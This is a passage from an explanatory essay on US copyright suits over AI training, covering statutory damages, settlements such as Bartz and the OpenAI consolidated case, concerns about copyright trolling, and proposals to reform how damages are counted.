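*Ross* shows how the selection of cases that reach appeal can distort the law. The first appellate precedent on AI training comes from a case against a defunct company with unusually bad facts. If defendants with better arguments settle because they still have a business to protect, appeals courts will see too many weak defenses like Ross's. That seems a more realistic worry than courts never ruling on the merits.

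### The case against OpenAI

The largest test so far is in New York, where a judicial panel combined a dozen suits in April 2025, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*. More have joined since. The news publishers can claim the $8.1 billion minimum for their 10.8 million works without a class action because they own the works.

OpenAI and Microsoft have not settled with the plaintiffs. In September 2026 both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on points where the important facts are not in dispute. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI infringed by copying their works for training, partly from pirate sources, and that some of its outputs also infringe (Albanese, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI denies that its outputs infringe and argues that the training was fair use. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs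 in 20 million chats, or about one per 830,000 chats (PayAuthors, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026).

The plaintiffs have lost one piece of evidence on market dilution, the theory that Chhabria wanted the *Kadrey* authors to prove. In October, Stein struck a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI had accused the study's author of hiding a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies this, but the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request to strike the study.

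In its September 4 statement, the Justice Department urged Stein to find that AI training is fair use. This gave Chamber of Progress part of what it had requested in 2025. Thomson Reuters told the Third Circuit that the statement did not help Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. Ross lost less than four weeks after the department filed the statement.

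Stein has received an unusual number of amicus briefs, which are arguments from people who are not parties to the case. Albanese counted 52 by the October 30 deadline: 26 supporting the plaintiffs, 18 supporting the defendants and eight neutral. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein had approved 56 by November 6. Publishers, record companies and actors' and writers' unions back the plaintiffs. Library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and other AI companies such as Midjourney back OpenAI.

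The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief in support of neither party. Rijo reports that the foundation thinks training ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Matthew Sag, who studied copyright trolling, also filed in support of neither party, yet OpenAI included his brief in a selection of 20 filings that it presented as backing fair use. Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Sprigman, who have both criticised how courts award statutory damages, filed a neutral brief together.

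The parties have asked Stein whether OpenAI infringed, and a jury would normally set the damages later, so the size of the awards is not the main issue at this stage. An $8.1 billion minimum has so far not kept a judge from reaching the question of fair use. At its 2025 valuation of $500 billion, OpenAI could survive the minimum award but not the maximum. It evidently considers the maximum unlikely, or prefers the risk to paying whatever the *Times* would accept to settle.

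### The record labels, Suno and Udio

The music cases look more like what Chamber of Progress described. In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, two startups whose models generate songs, alleging that both had trained on their recordings without permission. They later added claims that the startups had bypassed YouTube's technical protections to get the audio. Courts count damages for bypassing such protections by act rather than by work, so downloading a song twice could count twice.

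Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both startups the next month. No judge had ruled on fair use in either suit, so the settlements left open whether a developer can train on recordings without a licence. They also left open whether downloading audio from YouTube is unlawful circumvention, and how fair use applies when a generated song competes with the recordings but copies none of them. The last question matters especially for music, because US law lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording without infringing the copyright in it.

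Universal and Sony are still suing Suno, though, and Sony is still suing Udio and has filed a second suit against it. In late November 2026, Suno faced nine copyright suits over music in three federal courts, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*. Any of these suits could produce a ruling on the merits, which Warner's settlement did not. Suno has far less money than OpenAI and should feel the threat of ruin more, yet it has chosen to fight most of the plaintiffs.

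### Other reasons to settle

Statutory damages are only one reason an AI company might settle, and the others are hard to separate from it.

The displacement argument is about defendants who would probably win, but Anthropic would probably have lost on the pirated books. The main uncertainty was how much it would owe. It was not paying for training on the books, the point on which it had won.

Suno and Udio wanted licences. Universal's settlement with Udio came with licences for a new subscription service, and Warner's settlements were also licensing deals. A music generator can offer more with the labels' cooperation, for example songs in the voices of artists who have agreed to take part. The companies might have wanted such deals even if statutory damages were much lower, though the threat of a large award probably raised the price.

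Litigation is also expensive and distracting, as *Ross* shows. But defence costs can't explain a $1.5 billion settlement, because no law firm would have charged Anthropic close to that much. In the BitTorrent suits, by contrast, settling usually costs less than a defence. If OpenAI spends $100 million on lawyers, that is only about 1% of the minimum award the publishers could claim, so it has good reason to find out whether they are right.

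A company might also settle because it fears an injunction against its model, which could hurt a startup with one product more than damages would. Lowering statutory damages would not reduce this pressure, and might lead copyright owners to rely on it more.

Copyright owners sometimes have a reason to avoid a ruling too. The *Bartz* authors had lost on training. If they had appealed and lost again, the Ninth Circuit's decision would have bound trial judges across the western states and hurt other copyright owners suing there. By settling, the authors collected $1.5 billion for the piracy and kept Alsup's view of training from becoming binding. Some cases would therefore end without a ruling even if defendants had no large damages to fear.

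### Which courts lose rulings

Big companies have often used their money to get a ruling. Microsoft and GitHub fought the $9 billion Copilot claim until they won in the Ninth Circuit, and Cox appealed the $1 billion verdict against it to the Supreme Court. A company that can survive a verdict that large has a strong reason to appeal. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) expected motions that could decide AI suits against Google, Stability AI and Nvidia this year.

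There is therefore little sign that large claims keep trial judges from ruling on AI training. Three have ruled, and Stein is likely to be the fourth. A settlement doesn't normally erase such a ruling either, because the Supreme Court held in *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage v. Bonner Mall* (1994) that parties who settle during an appeal are not usually entitled to have the lower court's decision vacated. More than a year after settling with the authors, Anthropic still relies on Alsup's fair use ruling to defend itself against the music publishers.

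But a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges. Alsup and Chhabria, who sit on the same court, disagreed about market dilution within two days of each other. Only an appeals court can resolve that disagreement for the Ninth Circuit, and the concern that large claims prevent rulings on the merits is stronger for appeals. *Bartz* was further along than any other case about a generative model when the settlement ended it. As of early December 2026, *Ross* is the only US appellate decision on whether AI training is fair use, and no appeals court has decided the question for a generative model.

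That looks more like a delay than a permanent loss. The August map showed a dozen other suits against Anthropic, and one of them could bring the same questions to the Ninth Circuit. *Kadrey* could also reach that court. Contreras noted in July that nobody had appealed the fair use ruling early and that a trial was scheduled on the remaining issues, so an appeal would normally have to wait until the trial judge finishes the case. If Meta and the authors settle first, the Ninth Circuit will lose another chance to rule.

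The risk that large claims will prevent a ruling on the merits is greatest between class certification and the end of an appeal, when a company faces the full damages and may have to post a bond for them. *Ross* avoided this stage because the Third Circuit heard the appeal before final judgment. If more trial judges allowed early appeals on fair use, appeals courts could settle the law before any jury set damages.

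## Which AI copyright suits would resemble trolling, and which would not?

Copyright trolling means bringing claims in bulk for revenue and settling them for less than a defence would cost. It depends on defendants who can't afford to fight. A company that sues 10,000 people for sharing one film each can ask for up to $1.5 billion in total statutory damages, and many of those people will find it cheaper to settle whether or not they shared the film. A company that sues one AI developer over 10,000 songs can ask for the same amount, but the developer can hire a large law firm and fight for years.

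| | Bulk BitTorrent suits | AI training suit |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Thousands, now usually one per suit | One developer, or a few |
| Works per defendant | A few films, sometimes ten or more | Hundreds to millions |
| Cost of filing | About $400 per defendant, with reused paperwork | About $400 once, then up to tens of millions of dollars in lawyers' time |
| Ability to defend | Poor for most people | Good for large developers, doubtful for startups |
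| Evidence | Mainly an IP address, which identifies the account holder | At best, the developer's own files and messages |
| Plaintiff's own business | Righthaven had none, while Malibu and Strike 3 sell films | Usually writing, publishing, music, film or photography |
| Who keeps the money | The plaintiff and its lawyers, in shares they don't disclose | In *Bartz*, the lawyers got 6.8% and the owners most of the rest |

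BitTorrent suits reach large totals by targeting many people, while training suits do so by claiming for many works against one developer. Suppose a film company demands $1,000 for each of ten films from 4,000 people, and a publisher demands $1,000 for each of 40,000 books from one developer. Each demand totals $40 million. Each of the 4,000 people faces a demand for $10,000 and would probably spend more than that on a trial. The developer might spend $5 million on its defence, so it has good reason to fight if it has a decent chance of winning. If it wins on fair use, the publisher gets nothing for any of the 40,000 books, whereas a film company that loses to one person can still collect from the other 3,999.

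Judges often define a troll as someone who cares more about making money from lawsuits than about selling anything, a definition Sag traces to his own work. *The New York Times* and the major record companies clearly don't fit it, however much they demand. Some other AI plaintiffs are harder to classify.

### Strike 3 against Meta

Strike 3, which files more copyright suits than anyone else in the United States, and Counterlife Media, another adult film company, sued Meta in July 2025. They allege that Meta downloaded their films through BitTorrent to train AI models, and shared the films with other users because BitTorrent rewards uploading with faster downloads. The suit now covers 2,973 films and could be worth up to $446 million, according to Van der Sar. The minimum would be about $2.2 million. The maximum is 22 to 30 times what some lawyers think Strike 3 makes in a year from suing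 individuals.

The two companies searched their archive of BitTorrent activity after learning that Meta had admitted to torrenting books. They found 157 downloads of their films since 2018 from 47 of Meta's corporate IP addresses. They then looked for other addresses with matching download patterns, which raised the total to 6,008 downloads of 2,396 films. Only 2.6% of the alleged downloads came from Meta's corporate addresses, and the rest of the case depends on tying the other addresses to Meta.

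Meta asked the court to dismiss the suit, relying on the Ninth Circuit's rule that an IP address alone does not identify the infringer. It argued that any employee, contractor or visitor could have downloaded the films. Judge Eumi Lee rejected this argument because the downloads from different addresses seemed coordinated (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). On one day in May 2023, the addresses were used to download both *The Big Bang Theory* and pornography with "bang" in the title. Several were used to download eight episodes of *Ted Lasso* out of order. Lee thought this looked more like a program searching for keywords than people choosing something to watch.

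She also held that the film companies did not have to show that Meta had trained a model on their films, because the alleged infringement was the downloading and uploading. So a ruling that training is fair use might not end the case.

The two sides are now gathering evidence. Van der Sar reports in *Meta Employees 'Interacted' With Pirated Copies of Adult Films, Filing Shows* that Meta's own search found several employees who seem to have viewed or opened the films. Meta says it has no evidence that these employees torrented the films, and that nothing it found was authorized or related to AI training. It also says most of its corporate addresses belonged to a public internet service it phased out in 2019. That can't explain everything, because some of the corporate downloads Lee relied on took place in 2022 and 2023.

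Strike 3's suit against Meta does not look like trolling. Strike 3 investigated in detail, won a contested motion and is pressing for more evidence from a company that can easily afford to fight. Meta's legal bills could exceed the $2.2 million minimum, which gives it some reason to settle, but it has fought anyway.

Strike 3 is also using its routine suits to support its suit against Meta. It sued an anonymous AT&T subscriber in March 2026, got his name through a subpoena, and concluded that he was an executive at Meta's virtual reality division. It now wants to link his case to the Meta suit and treat nearly 20,000 downloads at his home as evidence. Meta says he had left the company by the time of the alleged downloads, which Strike 3 disputes. Lee turned down the first request to link the cases, but Strike 3 can try again. The subscriber faces much the same threat of exposure as any other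 John Doe, even though Strike 3's suit against his alleged employer is ordinary litigation, so it makes more sense to judge each suit separately than to label the plaintiff.

### Authors who left the Bartz settlement

In autumn 2025 ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm, began advertising to authors covered by the *Bartz* settlement. It urged them to opt out and "fight for up to $150,000 per book" instead of accepting about $3,000. The lawyers for the class accused it of deceiving authors. Writer Beware's *Predatory Opt-Outs* quotes their motion, which described a "three minute" "claim application" that authorized ClaimsHero to take the author out of the settlement, so an author could have given up the payment while trying to claim it.

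At a hearing on November 13, Judge Alsup called the opt-out campaign "a fraud of immense proportions" and gave ClaimsHero 48 hours to correct its website and disclose that it had never litigated a case, according to the Authors Guild's *Predatory Opt-Out Scheme ClaimsHero Targets Anthropic Settlement Participants*. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Slams 'Hold-Up Artist' in $1.5 Billion Anthropic Pact* (2025) reports that twelve days later he ordered ClaimsHero to warn prospective clients that they could end up with nothing.

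ClaimsHero (2025) told the court that only six authors had signed up before it revised the website, and that all six swore they understood they were opting out. It also argued that the class's lawyers had a selfish reason to discourage opt-outs, since they could earn up to $375 million if the settlement went through. Alsup also complained, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Third Order on Status Report re Class Notice* (2025), that the class's lawyers had steered authors toward filing claims and away from opting out, though that doesn't excuse a misleading application form.

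ClaimsHero was still recruiting clients in July 2026, when Writer Beware found it advertising damages of up to $750,000 per work. According to a footnote, that figure combined the maximum award from each of five companies. Like trolls, ClaimsHero cited the statutory maximum to people who don't know how rarely courts award it, but it did so to attract clients rather than to frighten defendants into paying.

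The recruiting led to a lawsuit in December 2025, when ClaimsHero's partner law firms sued Anthropic and several other AI companies on behalf of six authors, led by the journalist John Carreyrou. One author has since dropped out. The authors filed individual claims together rather than a class action because they thought class settlements let companies buy off valuable claims for "pennies on the dollar". The *Bartz* payment is about 2% of the $150,000 statutory maximum per work, but four times the minimum.

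In June 2026 a judge ruled that the authors suing Anthropic, Apple, Google, Nvidia, Perplexity and xAI must sue each company separately, because the companies' alleged conduct did not arise from a common transaction. Judges had used the same rule to break up BitTorrent suits against thousands of people. The Daily Journal's *Authors must pursue AI copyright claims separately, judge rules* (2026) reports the ruling, and Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* lists the companies.

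Anthropic says Carreyrou and his co-plaintiffs sued too late. Copyright law sets a three-year limit, and Anthropic had disclosed its use of the pirated Books3 collection in a December 2021 paper, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic moves to dismiss John Carreyrou's lawsuit filed by 5 authors* (2026). Anthropic also argued that Carreyrou had not alleged that his books were in that collection. The plaintiffs amended their claims, but Anthropic raised the time limit again, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Authors' New AI Copyright Claims Fall Flat*.

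The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judge Pitts Order on Consolidated Briefing in Cambronne v Anthropic* (2026) schedules a December 2026 hearing on any motions to dismiss this suit and four related ones. The authors and Anthropic have agreed to hold a private mediation by June 14, 2027. But PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) notes that the court's rules require the parties to choose a process of this kind, so the agreement doesn't mean they are close to settling.

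Another suit, *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, has 100 plaintiffs, and each wants a separate jury trial. If each trial cost Anthropic $500,000, it would save money by paying each plaintiff anything less than that, even if it expected to win every trial. This pressure to settle is the closest any of the opt-out suits comes to trolling. A judge could reduce it by holding a few test trials first. The plaintiffs are also not getting quick money, since they have until the end of June 2027 to gather evidence and the judge won't set a trial date before a conference in March 2028, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Pitts sets the schedule in the opt-out authors' BitTorrent suit* (2026).

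Some owners may have wanted to use the threat of opting out as leverage. In December 2025 a Canadian publisher's lawyer contacted Anthropic seeking better terms. *Anthropic Judge Rebuffs Bid For 'Sweeter' Part Of $1.5B Deal* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that Judge Alsup said the publisher could opt out but could not "seek a sweeter deal than other class members".

Other opt-outs don't resemble trolls. Daniel Gilbert, who co-wrote *Hacking World of Warcraft*, is suing Anthropic over that one book without a lawyer, according to PayAuthors' *An author who opted out of the Bartz settlement sues Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could probably have paid him less than it would cost to defend the case, but it has denied infringement. Even if Gilbert would accept a small settlement, he has only one claim and so isn't suing in bulk.

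### Car photographs and Elvis Presley songs

Evox Productions, which photographs cars, accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of training image generators on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. If Evox registered all of them in time and a court counts each as a separate work, statutory damages would be between $75 million and $15 billion. Registration need not have been very burdensome, since 134 applications would cover 100,000 published photographs at 750 per application.

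The defendants could argue that all the pictures of one car count as one work. With 50 pictures per car, the 100,000 photographs would count as 2,000 works, and the minimum award would fall to $1.5 million. The Evox suit raises the usual worry about ruinous damages but little worry about trolling, because Evox is suing three companies over its own photographs, and image generators could plausibly reduce demand for them.

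The owners of 274 Elvis Presley songs can claim at most $41.1 million from a single infringer, because the range of statutory damages per song is the same however famous the song is. People pay to use these songs, so the owners don't need lawsuits to make money from them. Their suit is much smaller than Sony and Warner Chappell's against Anthropic, but neither looks like trolling.

### Real owners and opportunistic lawyers

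AI plaintiffs accused of trolling can reply that they own real works, that someone copied them, and that they are using a remedy Congress provided. This is a good answer for most of them, but Strike 3 could say the same about its suits against individuals, and would often be right. Ownership and copying give a claim some basis, but the defendant may still have paid because a defence cost too much.

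Critics can also point to how lawyers choose their claims. ChatGPT Is Eating the World describes the "playbook" of Susman Godfrey, one of the firms that represented the *Bartz* authors, and calls it a brilliant strategy. The firm sues over downloads from shadow libraries and seeks a class of owners who registered their copyrights in time, so it can collect full statutory damages without winning a claim over training. A critic might say the lawyers are pursuing the claim that pays best instead of the one their clients care about most, since many authors are more upset about training than piracy.

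That criticism seems unfair to the firm, whose job is to win money for its clients. It also got authors a large payment for copying the judge had already found unlawful. The criticism fits ClaimsHero better, because its advertisements emphasised an award that its clients were very unlikely to receive.

### Observed: bulk claims over online photographs

Claims over online photographs are a better guide than BitTorrent suits to how AI trolling might work. The defendants are often small businesses and bloggers, and the picture is visible on their websites, so the plaintiff doesn't need a subpoena to find them.

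The best-known example is Richard Liebowitz, a New York lawyer who sued websites on behalf of photographers. In *Usherson v. Bandshell Artist Management* (2020), Judge Jesse Furman counted about 1,280 cases Liebowitz had filed in Manhattan's federal court, and roughly as many elsewhere. Another judge there had already called him a known copyright "troll". In *Usherson*, Liebowitz sued over a photograph of Bob Dylan and stated in the complaint that it was registered, when it was not. Furman ordered Liebowitz and his firm to pay $103,517.49, and the court suspended him from practice later that year.

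Liebowitz, like Prenda Law, fell because he misled judges, not because of his business model. Other firms still make photograph claims in bulk. PicRights sends payment demands for news agencies, and the California law firm Higbee & Associates does so for photographers and agencies. Many recipients did use the picture without permission, and photographers have few other ways to get paid for such use. But a blogger who gets a demand letter can rarely tell whether the price is fair, and a lawyer's advice may cost as much as the settlement.

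Companies have made similar claims over house plans. In *Design Basics v. Lexington Homes* (2017), a decision that cites Sag, a company with about 2,700 home designs sued a builder over four of them. The Seventh Circuit ruled for the builder and observed that lawsuits had become a principal source of the company's revenue. Modest family houses can be laid out in only so many ways, so a company with thousands of plans can find one that resembles almost any such house. An owner of a huge photograph library could similarly find photographs that resemble AI-generated pictures.

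### Forecast: small developers and people who publish outputs

The AI suits discussed so far are mostly against companies with substantial money or investors. Bulk claims against small developers or people who publish AI outputs are still a prediction. Three groups seem most exposed to such claims.

A small startup that trains an image model on 200 registered illustrations risks between $150,000 and $30 million in statutory damages. A copyright case can cost $200,000 or more to defend, so the startup would save money by paying a $50,000 demand even if it were sure that its training was fair use. A troll would look for startups that can afford $50,000 but not a long lawsuit, and would skip those with no money.

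**Firms that adapt open models.** Anyone can download an open model's weights and train it further. A firm that does this may not know what was in the original training data. Copyright owners might argue that the weights contain copies of works the model has memorized, so everyone who distributes an adapted version infringes again. If US courts accepted this, damages would multiply with both the number of works and the number of firms. If a thousand firms each distributed a model containing 100 registered works, each firm would owe at least $75,000, for a total of at least $75 million. The firms would also be easy to find, because websites that host open models often list which model each one was adapted from.

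Suits against people who publish AI outputs could resemble trolling. A shop might put an AI-generated picture on its website without knowing that it closely resembles a registered photograph. The shop could still owe $750, or $200 if it proves that it was innocent, so paying a $500 demand would make more sense than hiring a lawyer. The shop also can't easily show that the resemblance is a coincidence, because it doesn't know what the model was trained on. Some AI companies promise to defend paying customers against such claims, which would discourage trolls because they would face the AI company's lawyers instead of the shop.

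### Cheaper searches and cheaper complaints

Image-matching software is good at finding copies of a photograph, even cropped or resized ones. When a news agency's picture appears on a blog, a match is strong evidence of copying. A generated picture usually isn't an exact copy, so the software has to look for resemblance, which is much weaker evidence of copying.

Suppose that 1,000 of ten million generated pictures online copy a registered photograph. A program finds 900 of them, but also flags 0.1% of the others, or about 10,000 pictures. If the owner sends a demand letter for every match, only about 8% of the letters will be justified. The owner could use a stricter program, but has little financial reason to do so if innocent people also pay.

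AI can also write the letters and complaints, which can make unprofitable demands profitable. Suppose each letter demands $1,000 and 10% of recipients pay, so a letter brings in $100 on average. If a person spends $150 worth of time checking the match and writing the letter, the sender loses $50 per letter. If software does both for $5, the sender makes $95 per letter, or $950,000 from ten thousand letters.

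Automation would make lawsuits cheaper too, but each would still require a filing fee of about $400. At $1,000 per settlement, a campaign of individual suits would lose money unless at least 40% of defendants paid. Automation should therefore increase demand letters much more than lawsuits. That would make the problem hard to measure, because demand letters don't appear in court records.

Defendants can use AI as well. Someone who receives a weak claim could ask a chatbot whether the photograph was registered in time, what courts usually award and how to reply. If this cut the cost of a basic response from $2,000 to $50, trolls would have to demand much less or provide better evidence. Defendants would still need a lawyer for a serious lawsuit, and a company generally can't represent itself in federal court. So AI probably helps both defendants and trolls most at the demand-letter stage.

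### What would make the forecast true or false

The forecast mostly concerns owners who register early enough to qualify for statutory damages, since a claim over one picture is rarely worth a lawsuit without them. But a company planning bulk claims could register its photographs 750 at a time, or buy a catalogue that was already registered.

Claims over copyright management information could avoid the registration requirement, although the Ninth Circuit's decision in *Doe v. GitHub* made them much harder to win. If other appeals courts disagree, trolls will have far more works to sue over.

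**Proof of copying.** Trolling is much less likely if owners have to show that a model trained on their work before they can sue someone over an output. Getting that evidence from the AI company could cost far more than a $750 award. If courts infer copying from a general resemblance and the fact that the model trained on pictures from the internet, the owner would need little more than a match found by software.

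Fee awards would reduce the settlement a troll could demand. Suppose the shop has a 90% chance of winning, a defence costs $10,000 and a loss would cost another $750. Its expected cost of fighting is $10,075 if it can't recover its legal fees, and about a tenth of that, $1,075, if it always recovers them after winning. But fee awards have the same weaknesses here as in BitTorrent suits, so the actual expected cost would be somewhere in between.

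If the forecast is right, court records should start to show the same few law firms suing many small businesses, each over one or two AI-generated pictures, and dropping most of the cases that defendants contest. If copyright owners keep suing mainly large developers, and courts keep ruling on contested issues in those cases, AI litigation will not have followed the pattern of the BitTorrent suits.

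## Which other liability designs have been proposed, and what would each do?

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $1 billion copied 500,000 works whose owners had registered them in time, and then lost its fair use defence. Training licences would have cost $100 per work, or $50 million in all. Under present law the developer would owe between $375 million and $75 billion, and the minimum is 7.5 times the licence fees.

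The table shows what this developer would owe under the main proposals for changing the formula. The last column gives the average cost of infringing if the developer has a 50% chance of paying. Where that cost is below $50 million, infringing is cheaper than buying licences, before counting legal fees and bad publicity.

| Rule | Total owed | Per work | Average cost at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
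| Present law | $375 million to $75 billion | $750 to $150,000 | At least $187.5 million |
| Award equal to the lost licence fee | $50 million | $100 | $25 million |
| Three times the licence fee | $150 million | $300 | $75 million |
| One award for the whole episode | $750 to $150,000 | At most 30 cents | At most $75,000 |
| One award per bundle, with ten works in each | $37.5 million to $7.5 billion | $75 to $15,000 | At least $18.75 million |
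| $200 minimum for a good-faith fair use defence | At least $100 million | At least $200 | At least $50 million |
| Cap of 5% of yearly revenue | $50 million | $100 | $25 million |

Lowering the total damages developers face wouldn't necessarily discourage trolling, which mostly targets people who can't afford a defence. Suppose a shop with $200,000 in yearly revenue puts one $100 photograph on its website without permission. Today it owes at least $750 unless it proves that its infringement was innocent. Counting by episode or by bundle wouldn't change that minimum, because the shop copied only one work. The cap of 5% of revenue wouldn't change it either, because the shop's cap would be $10,000.

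### Tying awards to the loss

Samuelson and Wheatland want courts to start from the owner's loss. They point out that one music company won $10,000, $30,000 and $50,000 per work in three suits over much the same conduct, with no explanation for the differences. Under their guidelines, an infringer with a plausible fair use defence would owe roughly the owner's loss plus the infringer's profits. An infringer that knew it was infringing, or was reckless, would owe two or three times as much. Courts would reserve higher multiples for worse conduct, such as repeat infringement or counterfeiting, and would require clear and convincing evidence of willfulness.

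Courts could adopt these guidelines without a new law, but the statutory minimums would still apply. Three times the $100 fee is $300, which is below the ordinary minimum per work, so a developer that knew it was infringing would still owe at least $375 million. Under the guidelines, courts would consider the innocent minimum of $200 per work when a fair use defence was close, but a developer that qualified would still owe at least $100 million. Samuelson and Wheatland therefore also want Congress to let courts go below the minimum when it is grossly out of proportion to the harm. The developer might then owe about $50 million if its fair use defence was close, and $100 million to $150 million if it knew it was infringing.

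They use a case against the investment firm Legg Mason to show that the minimum statutory award can be enough. A few of the firm's researchers had copied a financial newsletter for internal use, and a jury awarded its publisher $19.7 million for a loss of roughly $60,000. The minimum award would have been $180,000, three times the loss, and probably would have persuaded the firm to buy more subscriptions.

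Copyright owners fear that lower awards would turn infringement into a cheap licence. The judge who ruled against the music website MP3.com in 2000 warned that too low an award would tempt other internet companies to break the law. Samuelson and Wheatland reply that a court should set an award high enough to deter the defendant, not others. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because the defendant was once one of those others, and chose to infringe after considering what infringers usually pay and how often they get caught.

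Owners are right to object to awards that equal the licence fee, since a developer would then pay the fee only if it lost in court. Awards set at a large enough multiple of the fee can solve this problem. At three times the fee, infringing costs as much on average as licensing if one infringer in three pays, and more if a larger share pays.

Some countries already allow damages that are a multiple of the licence fee or the owner's loss. Poland lets an owner claim twice the licence fee, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld that rule in 2017. Chinese courts can award up to five times the loss for serious intentional infringement. They use a statutory range only when the loss, the infringer's gains and the licence fee are all hard to calculate.

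A court can award a multiple of the licence fee only if it knows the fee. Lou (2026), in *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes*, argues that the *Bartz* settlement supplies a benchmark of $3,000 per book. If a court tripled that figure, the developer would owe $4.5 billion instead of $150 million. But Anthropic paid to settle piracy claims under the threat of statutory damages, and it did not get a training licence. Treating the settlement as a licence fee and then tripling it would penalize the developer twice. Lou also thinks the settlement establishes a custom that AI companies pay for training data, which goes too far because the judge had ruled that Anthropic needed no licence to train on books it had bought.

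*Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements* would restrict statutory damages to owners who show that their loss is hard to prove. Under the Copyright Act, an owner "is entitled to recover" actual damages but only "may elect" statutory damages, and the paper argues that this difference in wording may let courts attach conditions to statutory damages. This reading seems strained, since "may elect" most naturally means that the owner gets to choose.

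The restriction would also give owners who had made their works easy to license less protection than owners who hadn't. Because the works the developer used have a known licence price of $100 each, their owners could prove a loss of $50 million and would get no statutory damages. If nobody had ever sold licences for these works, the loss would be hard to prove and the owners could claim at least $375 million. Owners who couldn't get statutory damages could still claim a share of the developer's profits, but nobody has a good way to trace those profits to individual works.

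The shop would owe $300, three times the fee. It could admit the infringement and pay, so a demand for $2,000 would be much less frightening. But the photographer would have little reason to sue, since the filing fee is about $400. A multiple therefore discourages trolling but also makes it harder for honest owners of cheap works to enforce their rights, unless they can use a class action or a cheaper tribunal.

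Sag's proposal is narrower. According to *Infringement Episodes*, he would lower awards only for first-time defendants in some file-sharing cases. That would reduce the threat to people accused of sharing a film, but it would not save AI developers any money.

### Counting fewer awards

*Infringement Episodes* proposes that Congress let courts make one award for a whole series of related infringements. The idea comes partly from criminal law. New Jersey courts, for example, ask whether several offences arose from the same episode before they allow a second prosecution. In copyright, a judge would consider four main things:

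- whether the defendant copied the works at about the same time and place
- whether the same evidence proves all of the infringements
- whether they were part of a common plan or creative project
- what a large award would do to the defendant, and whether the owner has already earned back the cost of making the works

Joel Tenenbaum, the student who owed $675,000 for sharing 30 songs, would have been a good candidate for a single award instead of one per song. The record companies could show that the songs were in his shared folder but not when he had downloaded each one. At the jury's rate, a single award would have been $22,500.

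The AI developer also fits the first three factors. It may have collected all 500,000 works in a few weeks, its download log would prove every copy, and it wanted all the works for one training corpus. If the judge treated the copying as a single episode, the developer would owe at most $150,000. That is 0.3% of what licences would have cost, so the award would hardly deter anyone.

Under the proposal's safeguard, judges should be less willing to combine awards when the defendant is a corporation, so a judge could refuse to treat the developer's copying as one episode. The developer would then owe at least $375 million, 2,500 times the maximum for a single episode. Both sides would spend heavily arguing about the meaning of "episode", and neither could predict the result.

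The proposal also needs a rule for cases with many owners. Ten thousand owners sharing one $150,000 award would get $15 each. If each owner got a separate award, the total would be between $7.5 million and $1.5 billion. Owners could still claim actual damages, but they would have to prove their losses, which statutory damages are supposed to make unnecessary.

Canada already has a similar rule for individuals. Someone who infringes for non-commercial purposes owes between C$100 and C$5,000 in statutory damages for all the works in a suit combined. The cap makes it much harder to threaten individuals with ruinous damages, but it has not ended bulk litigation. Voltage Pictures, the company behind the *Hurt Locker* suits, has also pursued Canadian internet subscribers.

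Another way to reduce the number of awards is to read the phrase "one work" more strictly. *Mountainous Awards for Molehill Infringements* proposes that every court follow the Second Circuit and count songs that an owner sells only as an album as one work. The Act treats a compilation as one work, and its definition of a compilation includes collections of "separate and independent works". On this argument, Congress therefore knew that the parts of a compilation might be valuable by themselves, and still allowed only one award. A song must have economic value of its own to count as a separate work, but that value isn't enough, so courts are wrong to give an award for every part that has it.

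This is a better textual argument than the one about "may elect", and the Supreme Court could adopt it without waiting for Congress. But its effect on the developer depends on how the owners published their works. If the developer copied 500,000 novels, each sold as a separate book, the total doesn't change. If it copied 500,000 photographs that owners had published only in collections of 100, they count as 5,000 works and the minimum is $3.75 million, well below the $50 million in licence fees. Owners could respond by selling each work separately as well as in bundles, which costs almost nothing online. The stricter reading would then mostly hurt owners who published their works before they knew about it.

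### Going below the minimum or capping the total

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2016) proposed more modest changes after a public consultation. It wanted Congress to list factors for judges and juries to consider, make the lower award for innocent infringement available in more cases, and reduce the risk of enormous awards against online services. DisCo's *Commerce Task Force Recommends Reforming Copyright Statutory Damages*, a post on a technology industry blog, reports that the list had nine factors, including willfulness and some relationship between the award and the injury.

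The third change would have let courts abandon per-work counting, but only when a company was liable for other people's infringement and had not acted willfully. The developer copied the works itself, so it would still owe at least $375 million for training. If it were liable only for what users did with its model, a court could award a smaller sum.

The change to innocent infringement would matter more for training. DisCo gives a good-faith fair use defence as an example of what might qualify for the lower award. At $200 per work, the developer would owe at least $100 million, twice the licence fees. That would deter infringement by the right amount if half of infringers paid. The change would also distinguish a developer that misjudged an unsettled question from one that knowingly used a pirate library. But nearly every AI company claims to believe in its fair use defence, and courts would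 have to decide which of them were sincere.

Congress has not changed the range since then. Canada's ordinary minimum for commercial infringement is C$500 per work, or C$250 million for 500,000 works, but judges can award less if a single medium contains many works and the total would be grossly disproportionate. A Canadian developer would first have to persuade the court that a training corpus counts as a single medium, a phrase that fits a newspaper or a disc more easily.

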